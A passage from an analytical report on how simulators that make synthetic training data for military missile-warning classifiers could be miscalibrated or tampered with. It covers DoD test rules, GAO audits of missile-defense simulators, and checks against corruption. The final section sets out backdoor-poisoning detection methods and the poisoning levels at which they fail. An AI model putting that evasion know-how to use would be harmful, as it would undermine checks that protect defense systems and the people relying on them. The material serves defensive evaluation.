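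Under these rules, a simulator that makes both the training and the test data must meet the strict accreditation standard, but the test is then not independent. Using a separate simulator for the training data makes the test more independent, but that simulator does not have to meet the strict standard. A program could avoid this trade-off by using two simulators and holding both to the strict standard, which the rules allow but do not require.

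For a simulator used only to generate training data, the manual mainly adds documentation requirements. The program's data plan must document the training data's preparation, quality, suitability, and limitations. The looser rules of the general instruction on simulators would very probably still apply.

### Data poisoning in survivability tests

Survivability is a system's ability to keep working under attack. The manual requires survivability tests of AI systems to include data poisoning and attacks on the finished software, such as inputs designed to fool it. Testers must also consider how an attacker could reach the data and the learning process. That language is broad enough to include a simulator, but the manual never names simulators as a route for attack.

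It also doesn't specify how to test for poisoning. Testers might deliberately corrupt a copy of the training data, retrain the classifier and measure the damage, or they might study whether an attacker could access the stored data. These tests would show how vulnerable the program is to future poisoning, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal that someone had altered the simulator a year earlier, before the developer trained the classifier.

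The manual's glossary defines data poisoning as a type of attack, but elsewhere the manual tells planners to prepare for "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". If the term includes accidental poisoning, test cases should allow for miscalibration as well as tampering.

### The developmental guidebook and the CDAO frameworks

Operational tests come late, when retraining a classifier is expensive, whereas developmental tests take place while engineers are still building the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) advises government teams on developmental testing. Unlike the manual, the guidebook is not binding.

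The guidebook explains that testers can't safely generalise from a few good results, because the output of AI software depends on its training data in complicated ways and can change sharply after a small change in the input. It recommends involving testers from the start of development. Testers who join before training could ask which simulator will supply the data and what live data support it, while the developer can still easily change either.

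The guidebook covers tests of the datasets as well as of the software trained on them, and it discusses who should verify and validate important features of the data. But its section on simulation for machine learning is only about two pages long, and the guidebook doesn't settle what must be shown about a training simulator. The Department of Defense left a more detailed discussion of verifying, validating and accrediting data and simulators to later editions, as it expands its own policies.

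The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced four test frameworks in May 2024, covering the trained software, its integration into a larger system, the people who work with it, and its operational use. Under the manual, the office issues guidance and best practices for testing AI, so the frameworks are best understood as advice.

Dividing the tests into four stages helps show where a simulator's error might be found. A test of the classifier alone may use only synthetic launches, in which case the error would go unnoticed. Testers can first compare the classifier with live data when it is connected to a real sensor, but they lose that chance if they feed synthetic launches through the connected system instead. Completing all four stages does not guarantee that anyone checks the simulator itself.

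The manual is the firmest of these documents on the three points that matter most here: it expressly permits synthetic data, requires accreditation for simulators used in evaluation, and requires survivability tests to cover poisoning. The guidebook and the frameworks can help testers do that work well, but they don't add a requirement to validate a training simulator.

### Binding law on the security of training data

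The legal text closest to covering the simulator is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Enacted in December 2025, the section orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the Department's AI. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, insider threats and supply chain risks.

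Its definition of the protected technology includes all components involved in developing and deploying an AI system, and specifically lists the data used in development and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. Synthetic training data clearly fit the definition. A simulator that generates the data is plausibly a component of development, and one used for testing may also count as evaluation software. No published ruling confirms this reading.

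The law binds the Secretary now, but it will bind contractors only after the Department writes the requirements into its procurement rules. Section 1513 requires a progress report to Congress within 180 days but sets no deadline for the framework. Security under the framework must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, which would favour strong protection for missile warning. But the framework must also give priority to the most capable AI systems, and a small classifier that sorts infrared signals may not be one of them. When the Department writes the contract rules, it must weigh the benefits of security against slower development.

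Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* predicts that the Department will enforce the framework partly through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking contractors' security. That is now less certain. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, which was due to begin in November.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a Department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The policy must include standards for testing and auditing AI systems so that they withstand corruption and unauthorised changes. Its list of threats includes supply-chain attacks and tampering with trained software, but not data poisoning by name. The Department also had to give Congress a review of its existing practices by 31 August. It is not publicly clear whether the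 Department met either deadline.

A broader presidential memorandum, dated 5 June 2026, requires national security agencies to test AI systems for security and reliability, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). Agencies must also use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify those systems. The memorandum partly responds to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, but its wording could also apply to tampering by a supplier.

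The False Claims Act, an older law, already gives contractors a reason to describe their data honestly, because it penalises people who defraud the government to obtain payment. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that contractors who misrepresent the origin or quality of training data could face a claim under the Act. A company that passed off synthetic launches as measured ones would take that risk. Because the Act targets deception rather than honest mistakes, the position would be different if the company had unknowingly used a miscalibrated simulator.

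Two U.S. Senate bills would go further, though neither is law. S. 4656 names unauthorised alteration of training data and evaluation pipelines. S. 5601 would require large AI suppliers to report sabotage and manipulation, within 72 hours in the most serious cases. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill applies to companies that have at least $100 million in relevant defense contracts and have either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use an AI model from a company that did. It would probably not cover a small firm that supplies a plume simulator.

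### Security advice

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) gives the most detailed advice. It lists poisoned datasets among the risks of acquiring AI and recommends recording where data came from and how reliable the data are. It also calls for checking the integrity of software and data, reviewing code, and limiting who can change what. Applied to a simulator, these measures would address a gap in the accreditation rules, which don't require anyone to confirm that the program now running is the one the test agency approved.

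System owners can choose which of the guide's measures to use, but other Department rules still require them to obtain a security authorization for every system. The guide does not apply to systems already in operation, though it encourages owners to use it when they upgrade. An older warning system could therefore keep using a classifier whose training data nobody had checked using the guide's measures.

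The National Security Agency and its partners issued separate guidance on AI data in 2025. The copy published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is addressed to defense contractors and owners of national security systems, among others, and warns that someone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the AI system's logic. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) notes that the danger includes subtle statistical bias as well as obviously false data. A simulator that makes every plume slightly too bright would introduce that kind of bias. The guidance is advisory, so a contractor has to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires it.

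### Requirements that the Department can waive

Even the binding parts of the testing manual could be waived or changed. In January 2026, the Secretary issued an AI strategy under the Department's newer name. The Department of War (2026) memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid use of AI. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute and directs officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* confirms the power to grant waivers.

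Federal law requires operational testing of major programs, and the board cannot waive that. The requirements for the four datasets and the data cards, and the rule that testers withhold the independent test dataset, come from a Department manual, so the board could probably waive them. It could probably waive the detailed accreditation procedures too. No waiver of these rules for a missile-warning program is publicly known, but the strategy has a classified annex.

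The same strategy makes simulation a priority. One of its seven leading projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and shorten the cycle of developing and using simulators. Faster updates could correct errors sooner, but each new version needs its own evidence that it is accurate.

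## How accreditation has worked in missile defense

The most detailed public evidence on how accreditation works in practice concerns the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops interceptors, radars and control software for shooting down incoming missiles. Its work overlaps with missile warning because both rely on SBIRS satellites and early-warning radars. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined MDA's simulators in reports from 2018, 2019 and 2024. DOT&E reviews the simulators every year.

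These simulators mostly test weapons, and none of the reports describes one that makes training data for a classifier. MDA is also unusual because in 2002 the Secretary of Defense freed it from many of the usual acquisition rules so that it could deliver defenses quickly. Defense officials told GAO that programs under the usual rules accredit their simulators before operational assessments, so MDA's record may be worse than average.

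### Deliveries tested mostly with unaccredited simulators

MDA can't run enough flight tests to assess the whole defense system, so it relies on ground tests in which simulators stand in for missiles, sensors and interceptors. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2018) checked how many of the simulators used to assess three sets of new capabilities were accredited for operational tests. The Army's operational test agency for missile defense decides whether to accredit them.

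GAO charted the share of simulators that were accredited. Defense News reports the shares as 30% for Enhanced Homeland Defense, 23% for the second phase of a missile defense for Europe, and 14% for improvements in telling warheads from decoys and debris, known as discrimination. These figures are consistent with GAO's written finding that most of the simulators were unaccredited.

The percentages depend partly on GAO's decision to count all the simulators of the natural environment, such as those for gravity and the atmosphere, as one. The test agency could not accredit eight of the most important of these for Enhanced Homeland Defense, so counting them separately would probably have put the accredited share below 30%. But the test agency had recently become stricter. Until 2015 it gave many simulators partial accreditation, but it then began rating each one as either accredited or not. MDA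 had also accredited its simulators for developmental tests. A simulator without operational accreditation could therefore still have been accurate.

GAO was concerned that nobody could be sure the simulators were accurate enough. It warned that one undetected error could distort the results for the whole defense system, because the simulators work together. To illustrate with invented figures, if a test used ten simulators and each independently had a 95% chance of being accurate enough, the chance that all ten were would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

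### Why MDA used them anyway

The most common problem was missing evidence. MDA had signed a plan that required it to send the test agency most of the evidence at least 60 days before an official ground test. Test agency officials told GAO that MDA had never supplied everything on time and had often missed later deadlines. MDA replied that the test agency had changed its requirements too recently for it to meet them. This explains some of the delay, but GAO had found similar problems since 2009. Failed and delayed flight tests had also limited the live data available, and MDA lacked technical information about some older systems.

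MDA went ahead with the tests and deliveries, although its own policy required accreditation. Waiting would have delayed the new defenses, and accrediting everything would have cost more. MDA estimated that it needed another $99 million for accreditation between 2017 and 2022, which would have added a quarter to the $395.7 million it had requested for simulation. According to the test agency, simulators that lacked accreditation at delivery generally never received it.

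GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019) describes an April 2018 memorandum in which MDA's director told all staff that the agency had a culture of tolerating insufficiently vetted simulators and accepting the risk too readily. He made verification, validation and accreditation a high priority.

In other cases MDA supplied the evidence, but it showed that the simulator was wrong. In 2016 the test agency compared simulated radar tracks with real ones and found that some simulated radars outperformed the actual radars. This also made other weapons look better, including ships that launch interceptors using data from a distant sensor. The test agency refused to accredit the simulators.

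Validation worked as intended here, but MDA used the results despite the refusal, and GAO found that MDA had not explained how the errors affected those results. A classifier trained on tracks from such a simulator would learn from cleaner data than the real radar provides.

### What decision makers were not told

When MDA delivers a new capability, it sends documents describing what the capability can do and its limits. GAO found that these documents omitted whether the simulators used in the tests were accredited and how the simulators' limitations had affected the results. Commanders use those results to decide, for example, how many interceptors to fire at each incoming missile. Congress and defense officials use them to decide what to buy.

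The test agency had begun briefing some military commands on the limitations, but congressional committees and many officials could not easily get the briefings. DOT&E's guidance already called for a clear warning whenever results came from an unaccredited simulator.

The Defense Department agreed with GAO's recommendations to accredit the simulators and disclose their limitations. In February 2022 MDA's director signed a new plan that set out the evidence and deadlines for accreditation, and by August 2023 the test agency had reported that only "a small number" of simulators remained unaccredited, according to GAO. GAO still lists both recommendations as open, and in December 2024 it was waiting to check whether the delivery documents for a new radar would include the missing information.

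### A test that ran the wrong threat representation

The test agency also struggled to establish which missile a ground test had simulated. In one test, the simulator for part of the defense system rejected the threat representation testers had chosen and ran its own instead. Officials told GAO that the test equipment could not produce the data needed to confirm that every part was responding to the same threat representation. Other parts could therefore have made the same substitution without testers knowing. MDA was working on a fix.

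Nothing suggests that anyone caused this deliberately, but testers would have had the same difficulty detecting the change if an insider had swapped the threat representation. The accreditation rules described earlier don't require proof that the simulator now running is the approved one, and in this case testers could not confirm that the input was the approved one either.

GAO checked whether MDA had followed accreditation requirements and disclosed limitations. Its findings are good evidence of poor diligence before 2018, but they do not establish whether anyone had tampered with a simulator, because GAO was not looking for altered code or data.

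### Threat representations that intelligence analysts had not validated

MDA builds its own threat representations from intelligence assessments, adding the detailed trajectories and signatures that its simulators need. GAO reported in 2019 that MDA had not obtained the required validation from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for any of the many threat representations it had developed since 2004.

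MDA used these threat representations beyond testing, as the basis for the algorithms in its sensors and interceptors that decide which object in a group is dangerous. An error in a threat representation could therefore pass into software used in combat, much as it could pass into a classifier through synthetic training data. GAO does not say whether any of these algorithms used machine learning.

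MDA and the intelligence analysts each had reasons for the lack of validation. The analysts built their own threat representations, but these generally did not work with MDA's simulators and lacked the necessary detail. The analysts had also told MDA that they had too few staff to build as many as it needed. MDA believed that analysts would not validate another organisation's work. The analysts said they could, but only if they knew in detail how MDA had built it. MDA officials considered that impractical because analysts would have to work alongside MDA's engineers. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had concluded in 2010 that such close work was necessary to plan for emerging threats.

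The analysts worried about the engineering judgements MDA made when it filled in details, and they wanted their caveats to stay with the data. Suppose an analyst estimates that a missile's exhaust velocity lies within 5% of some value, and an engineer enters only the central figure. Every simulated launch would then use that figure, and none would reflect the analyst's uncertainty.

GAO warned that without independent validation, "flaws or bias" could go undetected. It cites a 2008 publication by the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that supported MDA's work, which described pressure to tailor simulated missiles to what the current defense could feasibly handle. Someone who gave in to that pressure would deliberately bias the threat representation, though without meaning to sabotage the defense. A classifier trained on the resulting data could recognise these tailored missiles better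 than real ones.

There was also disagreement about how well MDA's work matched the intelligence. In September 2018, MDA told analysts that it could trace every target, simulator and test back to intelligence data. A month earlier, an Army memorandum had reported that the test agency could certify only some of the threat representations in a recent ground test. However, the test agency had been able to trace the threat representations in other ground tests to intelligence data.

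Even an accurate copy of the intelligence could be out of date. Ballistic missile flight tests around the world rose from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016, and analysts struggled to keep up. MDA made some recent design decisions using assessments written between 2014 and 2016.

MDA had started involving analysts more before GAO published its findings. The two sides held 93 meetings on threat representations from 2015 to 2018, and in May 2022 they signed a memorandum creating a permanent Joint Threat Modeling Program. GAO has since closed all three of its 2019 recommendations as implemented, including the one on validation.

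Joint development removes the main obstacle because analysts can now see the assumptions as engineers make them, but it may also make the analysts' validation less independent. GAO closed the recommendation because the Department had established a process. GAO does not report how many threat representations DIA has validated.

### The dispute over the Next Generation Interceptor

MDA is developing the Next Generation Interceptor to supplement and eventually replace the interceptors that defend the United States against long-range missiles. In 2022 the Pentagon's research and engineering office rated the program's technical risk as high, partly because MDA's simulators needed further development before MDA could use them to fully evaluate the interceptor.

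GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) recommended that MDA use simulators that "fully represent stressing intercept conditions" for the program's critical design review and other major decisions. Stressing conditions are the hardest ones the interceptor is likely to face. The details are not public, but GAO found that these conditions matched how military commanders intended to use the interceptor.

The Department rejected this recommendation and three of the other four. It argued that agreeing could imply that MDA was not already improving its simulators. MDA was using medium-detail simulators for the early design and planned to use high-detail ones for the critical design review. The Department added that the most detailed simulators need the interceptor's actual flight software and hardware, which did not yet exist. GAO answered that the Department had not explained how the simulators would be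 ready before the decisions that depended on them.

Engineers can't run flight software before it is written, as the Department said, but that did not explain why MDA had cut back other simulation work. In February 2024 the test agency told GAO that MDA had suspended development of a new digital simulator for several years. DOT&E officials considered that simulator essential for assessing the interceptor. The Pentagon's cost assessment office warned that weak simulators would increase the program's risk, since MDA planned to rely on them instead of more extensive flight tests.

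A year later, *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding* (Sherman, 2025) reported that DOT&E was still warning about the simulators needed to assess this interceptor and another in development.

Despite the Department's objections, GAO now lists all five recommendations as implemented. In September 2024 the Pentagon's acquisition chief directed MDA to address the program's risks, and in January 2025 MDA responded with a list of planned actions. MDA's budget request for fiscal year 2027 roughly tripled planned spending on simulation development over five years, an increase of about $100 million a year. GAO accepted the plans and the budget request as sufficient, but neither is evidence that the simulators already represent the hardest conditions.

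### DOT&E's findings since 2024

In its chapter for fiscal year 2016, DOT&E noted that it had reported the lack of accreditation every year since 2010, and that this lack limited its use of simulator results in quantitative evaluations.

The accreditation rate has risen since then, but DOT&E judged the simulators "not adequate to conduct operational assessments" in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal year 2024. This judgment and the test agency's statement that only a small number lacked accreditation could both be true, because a simulator accredited against older missiles may not represent newer ones. DOT&E found that adversaries were developing missiles faster than MDA could develop threat representations.

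The following year, DOT&E reported that MDA's simulators were gaining independent accreditation at a higher rate, but that "significant gaps remain". The Patriot air defense system still had no accredited simulator, and nobody had validated the simulation of debris after an interception. DOT&E also described MDA's analysis of real-world events during the year as highly valuable. Such events can provide live data on conditions that planned tests do not cover.

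DOT&E can also reject results. In one Army case, unlike the earlier cases at MDA, missing accreditation had a clear consequence. In November 2023 the Army used unaccredited simulators to assess a new air-defense radar in a three-day simulated battle. This departed from the plan DOT&E had approved, and DOT&E ruled the assessment inadequate to judge the radar's performance. The Army began another assessment in July 2024, this time with flight tests and conditionally accredited simulations.

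### Independent review after the 2025 staff cuts

In late May 2025, the Defense Department ordered cuts to DOT&E's staff. The office's annual chapters on missile defense list the tests held each fiscal year (October to September) and mark the ones that DOT&E observed. The totals below are counts of those entries.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests listed | 33 | 22 |
| Tests DOT&E observed | 13 | 5 |
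| Tests conducted under a DOT&E-approved plan | 10 | 11 |
| Of those, tests DOT&E observed | 9 | 4 |

The staff cuts can't explain all of the drop from nine of ten tests observed to four of eleven. Of the seven tests under approved plans that DOT&E did not observe in fiscal 2025, four took place before June. The lists don't include a reason for DOT&E's absence.

DOT&E also observed both sets of official simulator runs listed for September 2025, more than three months after the order. These runs tested how well ships could defend themselves against ballistic and hypersonic missiles. DOT&E can analyse a test's data without watching the test, so its attendance is only a rough measure of independent review.

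The cuts did not change the test agencies' power to accredit simulators, but they are more likely to affect DOT&E's second opinion. In fiscal 2024 the office approved 65 test plans and published 47 reports across all weapons, according to its *Executive Summary*. With fewer people, it will have to do less, take longer or examine each program less closely. These figures cover only one year and most are from before the cuts, so they can't establish which has happened.

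DOT&E published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* in March 2026, signed by an official temporarily performing the director's duties. The report called for "rigorous" verification, validation and accreditation because safety, security and cost limit live testing. If the Department follows this advice, DOT&E will have more simulator evidence to review.

### Warning satellites and early-warning radars

The Air Force developed and accredited a simulator of the SBIRS missile-warning satellites for its own purposes, but MDA needed a modified version for missile-defense tests. The test agency and MDA accredited that version in 2017, according to GAO. So a warning-satellite simulator can be accredited, at least for representing the satellites in a test, which is a separate use from producing training images.

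Keeping the accreditation current was less certain. MDA paid to develop the modified SBIRS simulator but not to verify, validate or accredit it, and had no written agreement with the Air Force about who would. GAO pointed out that future satellite upgrades would require new evidence, and recommended written agreements with every service that operates part of the defense system. MDA completed one with the Army in May 2025 but told GAO that agreements with the other services were unnecessary. Those services include the Space Force, which now operates the SBIRS satellites. GAO closed the recommendation.

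In April and May 2025, the Space Force used simulation in an operational test of the early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska. The radar had received an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification, with new software that classifies objects for missile warning. DOT&E approved the test plan but did not observe the test. In its brief description, DOT&E did not specify whether the software learned from examples or whether the simulators were accredited. Still, the test shows that the Space Force uses simulation to evaluate this kind of software, so an inaccurate simulator could have led testers to the wrong conclusion.

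Testers have also examined how well warning radars could withstand cyberattacks by insiders and people with nearby access, at Cape Cod, Massachusetts, in March 2024 and at Fylingdales, Britain, in July 2025. DOT&E observed only the first test. The other cyber tests listed for those two years covered weapons, radars and command software, and none examined whether someone could alter a simulator.

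## Checks that could expose a corrupted simulator

Engineers in fields such as hypersonic flight and robotics have published checks that could find many simulator faults. No public document describes which of these checks American missile-warning programs use, so any claim here about how the checks would perform in those programs is an inference. The missile examples are invented.

### Known answers and conservation laws

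The simplest check is to run the simulator on a problem whose answer follows from a formula. A tester can compare an infrared simulator's output with the exact radiance of a uniform slab of gas, or a radar simulator's output with the exact echo of a metal sphere.

The full equations for a plume have no such formula, so engineers use the method of manufactured solutions. The tester chooses an answer, such as a smooth pattern of temperature and speed, and substitutes it into the equations. The pattern won't satisfy them, so the tester calculates what is left over and adds it to the simulator as an extra term. The chosen pattern is now the exact solution of the modified problem. The tester solves that problem with smaller and smaller cells and measures how quickly the error shrinks:

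p = log<sub>2</sub>(e(h)/e(h/2)),

where e(h) is the error with cells of size h. If theory predicts that p should be 2, halving the cell size should divide the error by four. A coding mistake usually makes the error shrink more slowly or stop shrinking.

Freno, McDoniel and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Verification Techniques for Particle-in-Cell Simulations with Direct Simulation Monte Carlo Collisions*, extended this method to programs that follow sample particles, as a plume simulator must do in very thin air. They deliberately inserted two mistakes into the collision calculation. The first, a wrong sign in the average velocity of a colliding pair, stopped the errors in the particles' positions and velocities from shrinking, but the angles at which particles bounced apart looked normal. The second swapped the two particles' velocities in half of all collisions and did nothing in the rest.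 This gives the right result on average, so positions and velocities passed the test, and only the angles revealed the fault. A mistake in a launch simulator could go unnoticed in the same way if testers check only total brightness.

The method also works for radar. In *Code-Verification Techniques for an Arbitrary-Depth Electromagnetic Slot Model* (2025), Freno, Matula and colleagues tested a program that calculates how radio waves scatter from a metal object with a narrow gap in it. They separately measured or removed each source of numerical error, including the use of flat patches to represent curved surfaces. An earlier paper on a similar program, *Manufactured Solutions for an Electromagnetic Slot Model* (2024), includes tests with and without coding errors.

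Another check is whether the simulator conserves energy. Above the atmosphere, a coasting missile keeps the same energy per kilogram, v²/2 − μ/r, where v is its speed, μ is the Earth's gravitational parameter and r is its distance from the Earth's centre. A missile that burns out near the surface at 7.0 km/s must slow to 5.66 km/s by an altitude of 1,000 km. If the simulator gives 5.80 km/s, its equations or time steps are wrong. This check can miss incorrect inputs, however. If the developer entered an exhaust velocity 1% too high, the simulated missile would burn out at about 7.08 km/s and reach 1,000 km at 5.76 km/s. Both speeds are wrong for the real missile, but the simulator would pass because energy is conserved.

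Known-answer tests use special problems, so they would miss a fault like fast16's, which appeared only in full-scale runs. A conservation check takes so little computation that a developer can apply it to every synthetic launch.

### Repeating the run on another machine

If a developer repeats a run with the same inputs and random numbers, the results should agree almost to the last digit, so this comparison is far more sensitive than one with live data. A single plume that is one standard deviation too dim would not look unusual among real measurements, but it would clearly differ from the same plume in the other run.

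Suppose tampering on one computer affects 1% of launches. Repeating all 10,000 launches in a training set on a clean computer would produce about 100 mismatches. Repeating only 100 of them, chosen at random, would have a 63% chance of including at least one affected launch.

The second computer has to differ from the first in ways that keep the malware from corrupting its results too. Fast16 could infect other machines on the same network, but it did not infect those running certain security products unless its operators forced it to. SentinelLABS found that it altered only programs built with Intel's compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program. An engineer who had the source code might therefore have obtained correct results by rebuilding the simulator with another company's compiler.

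Different compilers round numbers slightly differently, so the tester has to allow for tiny differences in the results. Repeating a run on a second machine can't reveal a mistake in the source code or the inputs, because both machines would reproduce it.

### Comparing independently written simulators

A second simulator can expose coding mistakes that a known-answer test misses. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) describes how Sandia National Laboratories tested its hypersonic flow program, SPARC. Known-answer tests using manufactured solutions revealed a fault at the edges of the computed region, but they couldn't test the chemistry because the same code calculated the reactions in both the simulation and the expected answer, so any mistake cancelled out. Plume simulators also calculate chemical reactions, so known-answer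 tests of them probably have the same limitation.

The Sandia researchers wrote a separate program for the chemistry and the exchange of energy between molecules. They took its constants from the original publications and compared its results with SPARC's at 131,072 combinations of temperature and gas density. The calculated energy exchange differed by more than 1% in 29% of cases and by more than 10% in 8.7%. The main cause was a table in SPARC that had the wrong constants for nitrogen and oxygen colliding with nitric oxide.

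A second fault made SPARC stop a calculation before it was accurate enough, but only in a few cases at low temperatures. The fault did not show up in the molecules' vibrational energy in samples of up to 32 combinations, but it did in samples of 64 and 128. In a realistic test flow, correcting both faults changed the pressure on a surface by up to 1.4% and the heating by up to 2.7%. Someone comparing only the final results might have dismissed such small differences.

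The comparison worked so well because both programs used the same equations and were supposed to use the same constants, so their results should have agreed almost exactly. Simulators that use different approximations can differ by several percent even when neither contains a mistake, so comparing them can miss a fault whose effect is smaller than that.

Two simulators can also share an error. If S is the shared error and a and b are the errors unique to each simulator, the difference between their results is

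(S + a) − (S + b) = a − b.

Comparing two simulators doesn't reveal the errors they share. For example, if one makes plumes 20% too bright and the other 18%, their results differ by only two percentage points.

Infrared simulators that use the same list of spectral lines may share its errors. *H₂¹⁸O in the terrestrial planet-forming regions of protoplanetary disks* (2026), an astronomy paper, reports that a bug in the widely used HITRAN 2020 database sometimes left out strong water lines. The 2024 release fixed the bug. The paper's examples lie near 23.5 µm, far from the main plume bands, but two simulators using the 2020 release would have had the same gaps.

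Lists with different names can also have the same origin. *ExoMol line lists – LXIII* (2025) reports that the HITEMP 2025 database adopted another group's carbon dioxide list for all wavelengths longer than about 0.83 µm, which include the bands near 2.7 and 4.3 µm. Comparing a simulator that uses HITEMP 2025 with one that uses the original list would therefore be a poor test of the carbon dioxide data.

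Climate researchers have the same problem with shared code. *ClimateSet* (2023) notes that simulators from different institutes can contain the same atmospheric component, and *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) notes that centres sometimes write components in similar ways. *Multi-model ensembles for ecosystem prediction* (2017) cites work that drew a family tree of climate simulators, and a later analysis in which their shared error was the major source of uncertainty. Plume simulators have shared code too, as SPIRITS once contained a simplified version of SPF. Before a tester counts agreement between two plume simulators as evidence, someone should trace where each got its code, optical data and threat representations.

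### Signing code and input files

A digital signature can show whether a file has changed since an official approved it. A mathematical function turns the file into a short fingerprint, and altering even one character produces a different fingerprint. The official signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature is genuine and that the file's fingerprint is unchanged.

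If an insider changes the propellant in a signed threat representation, the signature check fails, even if no reviewer knows what the foreign missile burns. Signatures could also help with the problem GAO found in a missile-defense ground test, where part of the system replaced the chosen threat representation with its own. If each simulator had recorded the fingerprint of the file it actually loaded, testers could have seen the substitution.

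A signature can't show that the approved file was correct. A file signed with a wrong refractive index would still pass the signature check. Rathbun and colleagues studied an attacker who builds a fault into a simulator before releasing it, and a signature on that simulator would be valid.

Signing the simulator alone would not have stopped fast16, because the malware left the stored file unchanged. Signature checks therefore have to cover the rest of the computer too. Symantec reports that fast16 also copied the dates of genuine Windows files onto its own, so file dates could not help identify it. It advises organisations to list the drivers (low-level system programs) on their computers, investigate any that are unsigned or unfamiliar, and block programs that nobody has approved.

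### Training on two simulators

A developer can train one classifier on each of two simulators and compare their decisions on the same events. In the earlier threshold example, a simulator with plumes 20% too bright led to a threshold of 1.5, while an accurate one would have led to 1.25. The two classifiers would disagree about the 3.9% of harmless events that score between those values. With 6,500 events a month, that would be about 250 disagreements, which the developer could find without any live launches. The disagreements would show that something was wrong, but not which simulator was at fault.

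The closest published evidence comes from robotics, where the trained software controls movement instead of classifying images. *UniLab* (2026) describes training controllers in each of two simulators and running them in both. On most tasks they succeeded every time in either simulator, but on a shuttle run their success rate dropped noticeably in the simulator they had not been trained in.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), a high score in the training simulator was no evidence of good performance elsewhere. The simulators were neural networks that had learned to imitate a robot's motion. Controllers trained in three rebuilt versions scored between 3.79 and 5.13 in their own simulators, compared with 2.07 for a controller trained in the original. In a separate physics simulation, the controllers from the rebuilt versions fell over in every trial, while the controller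 from the original fell in 10%.

The second simulator is most useful if developers can't adapt to it. *SimEX* (2026) uses a second simulator as a stand-in for a physical robot. This simulator has different physics software, 3D objects and image rendering, and the AI agent that writes the robot's code can't inspect it. A test agency could likewise withhold its simulator from the developers of a missile classifier.

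Software that passes in simulation can still fail in reality. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), 28 disturbances that seemed harmless in simulation drove a physical robot out of bounds. Simulation missed about a third of the disturbances that caused real failures.

### Using live launches that nobody has trained on

A custodian can withhold recordings of real launches from everyone who works on the classifier, the simulator or the threat representations. The Defense Department's independent test dataset already works partly this way, but it may contain only synthetic data.

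*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) shows how much worse software can perform on real images than on synthetic ones. The software estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a picture. In one run, with most of the network fixed and no variations added to the training images, the average orientation error was about 60 degrees on synthetic images, 100 degrees on real images lit by lightboxes, and 117 degrees on real images lit by a sun lamp. Random guessing would give about 126 degrees. The synthetic score was already poor, but it didn't show that the software was almost useless under the sun lamp.

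Launches reserved for testing lose their value once developers adjust the classifier in response to the results. New missile tests and space launches avoid this problem if developers sign and record predictions before each one, such as the plume's brightness and the time of burnout.

Space launches are frequent enough that testers could collect the roughly 32 measurements needed to detect a moderate bias in a few months, if the satellites had a good view. If testers repeated the usual 5% significance test after every launch, they would have about a 25% chance of wrongly flagging an accurate simulator over 20 launches, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

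Space launches can't be used to test the description of a foreign missile, which also limits their use in fine-tuning. Many space rockets burn liquid fuel, so their plumes contain no alumina and can't be used to test the optical data that Bobba suspected.

### Searching the training data for poison

Common methods for finding poisoned data examine how a trained network responds internally to each example. The spectral method gives example i the score

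s<sub>i</sub> = ((a<sub>i</sub> − ā) · v)²,

where a<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers that the example produces in one layer of the network, ā is the average for its class, and v is the direction in which the class varies most. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that examples with the same backdoor trigger resemble each other more than they resemble clean ones, so they stand out in this direction. Another method, activation clustering, divides each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it is small enough.

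Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of everyday pictures in ten classes. The poisoned images had a small bright square in one corner and were all falsely labeled as the same class. These are the results for CIFAR-10. A spectral result of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

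| Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | Poisoned images found by clustering | Spectral result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

At the highest poisoning level, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time, but neither method detected it. Clustering probably failed because it only flags groups smaller than 35% of a class. Tamang offers no explanation for why the spectral method failed. On the X-rays, where the poisoned share of the class reached only 28%, clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images. The methods can also raise false alarms. In two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged 3% or more of the images.

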